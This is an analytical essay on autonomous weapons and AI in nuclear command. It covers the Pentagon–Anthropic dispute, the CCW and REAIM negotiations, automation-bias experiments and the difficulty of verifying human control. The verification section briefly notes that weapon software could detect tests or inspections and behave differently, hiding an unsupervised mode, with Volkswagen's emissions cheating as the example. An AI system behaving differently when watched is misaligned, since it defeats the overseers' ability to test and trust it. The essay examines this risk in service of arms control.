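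The Pentagon is organising to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

### The contract dispute with Anthropic

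A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed how the government interprets its own policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, more widely than the others, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon then asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its rules but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

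Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. Officials had become concerned after Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, which reportedly played a part in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. They feared that a supplier that disapproved of an operation might try to limit the department's use of its model.

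On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for a stay, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, undid the injunction.

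The dispute is evidence about who gets to decide whether a frontier model can run an autonomous weapon. It does not show that the Pentagon had built such a weapon, and the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in one. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If Amodei was right that frontier models were not reliable enough, a weapon run by one should have failed the Pentagon's own tests, and the clause Anthropic wanted would have forbidden little that the directive allowed. But the clause would have given a company a say in a decision that the directive leaves to three senior officials, who can approve such a weapon without publishing their reasons.

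The June memorandum adopted the government's position in that argument. Its policy on "assurance" requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is slightly narrower, since a contractual limit on use does not necessarily give a company the power to switch a system off. Even so, a supplier that insists on stricter rules than the directive's now risks losing its contracts.

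### Britain, China and Russia

British policy sounds stricter than American policy, but the two may not differ much in practice. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on AI call for "appropriate human oversight", and an earlier policy paper promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", but "context-appropriate" gives British commanders much the same discretion as the word "appropriate" in American policy gives American commanders.

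Britain has also said that it does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them. How much that promise excludes depends on the definition of "autonomous". A 2017 doctrine paper from the Ministry of Defence reserved the word for machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time, though language models have since made such machines more plausible. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that this definition was out of step with those of other governments.

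China took a similar approach with a more elaborate definition. In papers for the CCW talks in 2018 and 2022 it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it, and in the later paper it called weapons of this kind unacceptable:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
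- it learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapon that an army would want to buy is unacceptable. The radar-hunting drone lacks two of them, since it attacks only radars and does not rewrite itself, and adding a cancel button would remove a third. The 2022 paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control, which means among other things that people can suspend them at any time. This would be a serious requirement if it applied to every weapon outside the unacceptable category. Horowitz's air-to-air missile would not meet it, because nobody can recall the missile after launch, but the missile isn't unacceptable either. The paper doesn't make clear how China would treat a weapon that fits neither description.

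So when China supports a ban, as it did in 2018, it is offering to give up very little. The ban it supported that year covered only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, not their development.

Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It considers existing law sufficient. In a 2019 paper it defined an autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Missiles and bombs are ordnance, so this definition excludes Horowitz's missile and arguably a drone that destroys itself by flying into its target. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia argued in a 2024 paper that talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

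| Country | What it says about human control | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The level, and whether anyone approves each attack |
| Britain | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | How much involvement a given context requires |
| China | Opposes weapons with five listed characteristics | Nearly all weapons that armies are likely to build |
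| Russia | Accepts the need for human control | The form of control, which each state would choose |

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The Biden administration tried to turn parts of the American approach into an international norm. In February 2023 it presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started this series of summits. The declaration lists good practices, including that states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI, give AI systems well-defined uses, test them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

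The first version also included a sentence that states should keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Its wording was almost identical to that of the joint paper Britain, France and the United States had issued in 2022. The revised declaration, which the State Department published in November 2023, omitted this sentence. It also dropped a request that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but kept the request for "appropriate care".

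The State Department does not appear to have said publicly why it removed the nuclear passage from the declaration. It most likely wanted as many states as possible to sign. It would be odd to ask a country without nuclear weapons for a promise about launching them, and governments that want to abolish these weapons may not want to endorse rules for their use. Because the passage was removed, the 58 states that had endorsed the declaration by November 2024 made no promise about nuclear weapons by doing so. Russia and China were not among them. Anyone who cites the declaration as a nuclear commitment is probably thinking of the February text.

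Ten months later, in September 2024, about 60 governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. It brought back the words on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions and added that this was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which presumably made it easier for supporters of abolition to accept. China attended but did not endorse the text, although it had supported the vaguer call to action at the first summit. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference suggests that China was unwilling to promise anything about the steps around that decision, though it may also have disliked joining a text it had not helped to write.

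Support dropped sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its 20 principles, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. China again did not sign, and this time neither did the United States. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restraining themselves while their adversaries do not. The principles were not binding, so signing them would have placed little legal obligation on the United States. The US refusal therefore looks more like a change of attitude towards such texts than a response to anything in this one.

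### Geneva, 2019 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only forum in which all the main military powers have negotiated over autonomous weapons for years. Governments adopted the treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has five protocols, each covering a category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in a formal expert group since 2017.

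The group's main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. States agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also refer to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but states did not agree that a human must control each use.

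A push for treaty negotiations failed at the review conference of 2021. Two years later the parties gave the expert group the weaker task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons under discussion. It describes them as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user's intervention in those tasks (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This is much closer to the Pentagon's definition than to the Chinese list, and it would cover both the radar-hunting drone and Horowitz's missile. China could accept it because agreeing to the description did not commit any state to give up the weapons.

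By September 2025, 42 states considered the group's draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty. The group finished its set of elements a year later, after the United States and Russia had weakened the text. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to turn the elements into a draft protocol over 25 days of meetings within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, pointed out that this was only a proposal to start negotiations and contained no specific prohibitions.

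Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, allowed more time. His draft provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Early in the conference week, a clear majority supported a 2028 deadline. By the end of the week, that deadline was almost all that remained of the plan.

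Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructed the changes:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
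| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia reportedly insisted on the last two changes. According to delegates in the corridors, the head of its delegation said Moscow had given him no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. It is less clear who removed the word "protocol". Løvold says the pro-treaty majority gave it up in stages to win over both Russia and the United States, but he does not attribute particular edits to the Americans. He wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings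 relies partly on what delegates told him. But Jurist also names both countries as opponents of a treaty mandate, and a Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* lists the United States among the states that opposed one. American diplomats were resisting a binding text in Geneva on the same day that Bessent announced an understanding with China on human involvement in military decisions.

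Removing "negotiate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on Russia's own proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that committee knew it was drafting a convention, whereas the CCW group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and only then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties must also make that decision by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still prevent a binding result after two years of work.

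### The argument over new law

American diplomats at the conference preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The United States explained its reasoning most fully in another government paper from 2018, on the humanitarian benefits of these weapons. It argued that automated identification and targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On this view, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. American officials have also said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law governs the technology.

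The majority replied that states did not write the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Russia can fairly answer that a weapon unable to meet these rules is already illegal to use. But the rules seem to assume that a person weighs each particular attack. When a commander releases a drone to search for two hours, it is unclear whether it is enough to weigh all the possible targets at launch or whether the commander must do so again when the drone finds one. The existing principles leave the answer to each government. A treaty could settle the question, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants one that preserves "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

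The American argument about accuracy does not really address this point. A treaty could permit accurate weapons and still require a person to limit where they operate, for how long and against what targets. Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar. The United States seems to object less to the content of such rules than to having a legal obligation to other states to follow them.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is defensible compared with the 2023 mandate, because the group may now draft an instrument and not just its elements. Supporters of a treaty compared the outcome with what most states had wanted a few days before. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous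 weapons*), although Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

No single state can block a text in the General Assembly, where large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted its first in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia against and the United States in favour. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3. In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, and the United States joined Russia in voting against. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the night in Geneva when no vote was held, 163 countries voted for another resolution. The resolutions call for reports, consultations and progress in the CCW. They do not oblige any state to keep a human in control, and a state that votes for one makes no promise about its own weapons.

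Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, groups of states banned them through separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could bind much of the world but leave out the countries whose crises an escalation model is most likely to describe.

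## How much control does a person have over a decision that machines prepare?

A government can keep a promise that humans will decide on nuclear use and still let software produce the warning, rank the options and determine how many minutes those humans have to think. The broader 2022 wording also covers the people who check the warning, but it may ensure only that someone is present. That person's presence helps only if they would notice an error and have time to act on it.

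RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) raised this worry before states made their promises, warning that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, shares the worry in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He said that the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving it authority over the weapons.

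### What the software does before the decision

US Strategic Command says it wants AI in the steps before a decision. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, called AI integral to the command's work in March 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he said in a speech in Tampa in August that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, and can provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly. He said AI would not replace humans for key decisions. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, so some of this is presumably still a plan. Salem's *STRATCOM* (2026) reports that he listed integrating AI alongside modernising nuclear command and control at a symposium in Omaha, also in August.

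Correll's assurance about "key decisions" leaves the same gap as the Lima statement. Flagging a change in Russian deployments is not a key decision, but it could start the process that leads to one.

It may also be hard to say which software belongs to the nuclear chain. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that the American nuclear command system consists of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many of them also serve conventional forces. The Pentagon could buy an AI tool for conventional intelligence, and a few years later its output could inform a nuclear decision, even though nobody had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

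Software can also influence which options a leader considers. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses from an algorithm that leave out more creative ones. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would like planners to have something of this kind. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a model that estimates China's reaction if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons:

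- a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan;
- a 20% chance of no response;
- a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam;
- a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

Peters made these figures up to show what the output might look like. He wants humans to keep the decision and treat the model as one input among several, but he argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Whether AI can do this is hard to check. Nobody has ever destroyed a Chinese naval base, so a planner would have no record of a similar attack to help judge whether 12% was a good estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation. A human adviser's guess would have the same problem, though "I doubt they would go nuclear" is more clearly a guess than a percentage is.

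### The minutes

Time pressure is worst when missiles are already in the air. Blair's timeline of a Russian attack suggests where faster software could help.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What faster software could change |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines | Little, since the engines have to be burning first |
| 1 to 4 | Warning teams judge whether the threat is real | They could finish sooner, or use more evidence in the same time |
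| 4 to 9 | Officers reach the president and whichever advisers they can find, and the briefing begins | The options could be ready sooner, but people would still have to get to a phone |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles | Almost nothing, since the missiles have to rise above the horizon |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos | Little, as long as officers authenticate the order and crews turn keys |

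A president who hears the briefing at minute nine and has just under ten minutes to decide must do so by about minute 19. If software cut three minutes from the preparation and the deadline stayed the same, the briefing would come at minute six and the president would have almost 13 minutes. He could use that time to ask the advisers what they think, which Blair's one-minute briefing hardly allows.

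The radars would still report between minutes 10 and 15, however, so all the extra time would come at the start, when the only evidence is from satellites. Faster software would lengthen deliberation only if the president chose to wait. A president who acted hastily could order a launch four minutes before the first radar report, compared with about one minute today.

AI could also lengthen or shorten the time a leader has to decide, according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Faster detection could "buy back time" and allow more deliberate thinking. But AI also speeds up conventional war, and a government that fears losing one within days or hours might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or pre-delegation (authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). Correll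 sees a similar danger in other countries' use of AI, though Russian or Chinese officers could say the same about American AI. He said in Tampa that adversaries could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

### What Petrov did

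The warning Petrov received in 1983 came from Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite early-warning system. On the night of 26 September, the system reported that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction.

He explained his reasoning in later interviews with the Washington Post and the BBC. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He did not entirely trust the satellite system, which was new, and the radar operators had seen nothing. But he was never certain, and learned he was right only when no missiles arrived. He also believed that his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would have reported an attack.

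The Future of Life Institute repeats Petrov's popular title, "the man who saved the world", and considers it very likely that the incident could have become a full-scale nuclear war. That assessment may be too confident. A report from him would have gone to senior officers, who could also have asked why radar had detected no missiles, and then to political leaders, who would have had to order the launch. Nobody knows what they would have done in the autumn of 1983, a particularly tense time.

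The case shows that a person at the warning step can overrule a machine that is wrong, but one success can't show how many officers would have done the same. Petrov himself seems to have thought few would have. The case is more useful for showing what made his doubt possible: the attack looked implausible, he knew the weaknesses of his equipment, and he had a second source that conflicted with the first. Future software could take away some of these advantages. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from many sensors into one assessment. An officer who sees only the combined result may never learn that the radar and satellite data conflicted. Horowitz adds that a military that trusted such a system completely might cut the number of watch officers, or remove them.

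### People who trusted the machine, and people who didn't

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks it as the top danger when people and machines work together in armed forces.

The best-known military examples are from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, and ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, but a person had to approve the shot. According to the British defence ministry's accident report, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system,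 and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units used the automated settings by default.

People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that told officers to distrust their computers would have encouraged this mistake, although it would have prevented the disaster described above.

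### The experiments

Accidents do not show how often people make such mistakes, so researchers have tried to measure this in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and had the chance to change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

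People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The share rose to 25% among people who knew a bit more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most, so a little knowledge seems to make people more deferential than none. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and it is sensible for people who can hardly do a task to listen to a well-tested adviser.

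Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. The rate at which people follow wrong advice is more relevant to false warnings. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for skill in the practice rounds and other factors, puts this rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

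The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates how often they did so. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% appears to include people who kept their answer because the algorithm agreed with them.

The future officers' better performance than civilians is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a crew in a nuclear warning centre would perform. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The researchers did not test whether the cadets' training caused the difference, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that this training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The study also did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to notice something because the machine gave no alert, although these are a concern for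 early-warning crews too.

A much smaller experiment comes closer to Petrov's situation. In *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, Tao gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

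| What participants had | Share who launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had failed badly in one of the first four | 9.1% |

The effect is large, and four good experiences were enough to produce it. But the groups were so small that the 31.4% represents only about a dozen launches. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice rather than to machines. Tao lists reasons the bias could be weaker in a real crisis, such as greater care when the stakes are real, and reasons it could be stronger, such as stress and years of good experience with the system. Escalation models should not use any of these percentages as the chance that an officer believes a false alarm.

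Real operations also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American army corps, using a Pentagon targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. A person can still approve each strike, but a staff of 20 cannot examine the evidence as closely as the larger cell did.

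### The case that AI could make nuclear war less likely

Much of this evidence concerns what happens when the machine is wrong. Supporters of AI in early warning answer that better machines would be wrong less often, and that people are not very reliable either. Software that compared the satellite image with radar data, the position of the sun and thousands of earlier images might have filtered out the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm before Petrov saw a warning. Saltini and colleagues expect this kind of comparison to reduce false alarms, confirm real threats sooner and help tell warheads from decoys. Unlike software, officers also get tired and frightened, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

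The largest gain in time might come well before a launch. If AI can spot unusual preparations days earlier, as Correll hopes, leaders could phone the other side or move their forces to safety without a 19-minute deadline. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AI could make a country's second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate, more resilient. A president who is confident that enough of them will survive does not need to decide before the missiles land, and that would help deliberation more than saving three minutes would.

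Horowitz thinks armed forces also have strong reasons to be careful. They want weapons that work, they dislike giving up control of them, and they test important systems rigorously. He expects governments confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI.

One country's better sensors can make another country less secure. If American AI could track Russian or Chinese missile launchers and submarines, those governments would have more reason to fire early. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and submarines are even harder to follow. Early-warning software also has to learn from simulated attacks, since there are no real ones, and an enemy could try to hack or fool it. He concludes that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about the overall effect.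 He suspects that both sides could be right at different times, with people trusting a new technology too much at first and too little later.

Three kinds of tests could provide evidence for the optimists' view. A military could run new software on old sensor data, including known false alarms, and on simulated launches. It would need to count the launches missed as well as the false alarms avoided, because a system that never gives a warning has no false alarms. In exercises, the military could measure how much earlier the briefing began and whether the people playing the president used the extra minutes or decided sooner. It could also occasionally give crews a wrong assessment to see whether they caught it. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published results from such tests.

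Testing crews would be as important as testing software. Suppose that a new system produces only a third as many false warnings, but that officers are 3.6 times as likely to act on each one, roughly the ratio between Tao's reliable-AI group and the group without AI. They would then act on 20% more false warnings than before. This is only an illustration, but earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If the officers had seen the system fail in training and stayed as cautious as Tao's third group, nearly all of the improvement would remain.

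## Can anyone check that a state keeps humans in control?

Nobody outside a government can currently confirm that it keeps humans in control of its weapons. Several methods could confirm part of this, such as that a launch crew exists or that an operator gave an order before a particular attack. No proposed method could rule out that a state has software ready to replace those people.

The recent agreements between Washington and Beijing do not attempt to verify human control. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel from the September summit have no verification or enforcement mechanisms. She treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate.

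### Why missiles are easier to check

The missile treaties of the Cold War relied on things that inspectors could see or measure. One of the harder cases arose under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from the outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and experts from either side could check the readings against an agreed physical standard.

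No instrument checks whether a weapon's software keeps a human in control. A drone that finds and ranks targets, then waits for an operator to say "go", could use the same sensors and computer to attack without the operator. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), two physicists from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons, wrote that making such a drone autonomous might take only a software switch. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that the option doesn't exist.

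Even if a state let inspectors read all the code on a weapon, the state could load a different version after they left. Inspectors might also learn little from reading the code of a weapon that runs on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Fujimoto and Benz think methods for translating those numbers into human concepts are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

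Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Useful military software may sit on civilian as well as military networks, and a drone or satellite with AI on board looks much like one without it.

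Nuclear command systems are also hard to check because their details are secret. To confirm that people control a launch, inspectors would want to know who receives the warning, who can give the order, how it reaches the crews and what happens if a link fails. An enemy could use the same information to plan how to cut a government off from its missiles.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model around this kind of problem. One state has promised not to arm and might cheat. The other watches, and can punish cheating by ending the deal and arming or attacking. The promise holds only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition is:

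[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value of keeping the deal compared with losing it, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 60. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and the other side needs at least a 44% chance of detecting it in each period. If G is 30, an 11% chance is enough.

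A state can make any cheating easier to detect by letting inspectors in, but inspectors also see things unrelated to the promise. They may learn where a base is vulnerable or how good the state's other weapons are. With enough access, the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

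In their starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. Similarly, during the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought the security risk was mild, as they eventually did for the INF Treaty.

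A deal on human control of weapons looks difficult on both counts. Forbidden software is cheap and quick to install, so a deal needs more monitoring. That monitoring could expose unusually valuable secrets, such as targeting methods and communication links. The model may even understate the difficulty, because in it the other side learns at once when secret arming succeeds. A state would struggle to hide a new class of warship for long, but it could hide a software mode until it used it in a war.

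### What outsiders could observe

Declarations of doctrine are the easiest evidence for a state to provide. A government that publishes which steps people control, and under what conditions, gives others something to compare with its later behaviour. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to do roughly this in 2025. In a country with an independent legislature, a domestic law adds some scrutiny by people who can see secret documents. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) recommended writing a human "in the loop" into US federal law, which would give Congress a clearer rule to ask officials about. But a government can undermine a declaration by writing it vaguely, adding secret exceptions, or lying.

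Weapons reviews could reveal more. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal. A published review could describe how the state tested the weapon, what the operator sees and which software changes would require a new review. But states don't have to publish any of this, and each state reviews its own weapons. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* argues that states have a strong incentive to share information because these reviews are technically and financially demanding. They could share test methods without sharing results. Perry World House adds that because AI has commercial origins, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and an agreement could refer to them. A shared method would show that a state knows how to test for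 human control, but not that a weapon in service still matches the version it tested.

In a demonstration, a state could show foreign officers that a drone finds a target and then waits for approval. This would prove that the drone has a supervised mode, but not that it lacks an unsupervised one. Software can also recognise a test and behave differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and make the engine run more cleanly. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent check for a weapon would be to observe it in combat, which no state will arrange for its rivals.

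Observers at an exercise could watch people and machines work together for several hours. They could see whether officers receive the satellite and radar data separately, how long they have to judge a warning, and whether anyone ever rejects the software's assessment. They could also note the number of staff, since a smaller watch has less capacity to question the machine. The host could make these observations useless by staging the exercise, adding officers who have no real function, or using a faster procedure in wartime. Under Kahl's more modest proposal, the United States and China would notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms, and afterwards share what they had learned about safety.

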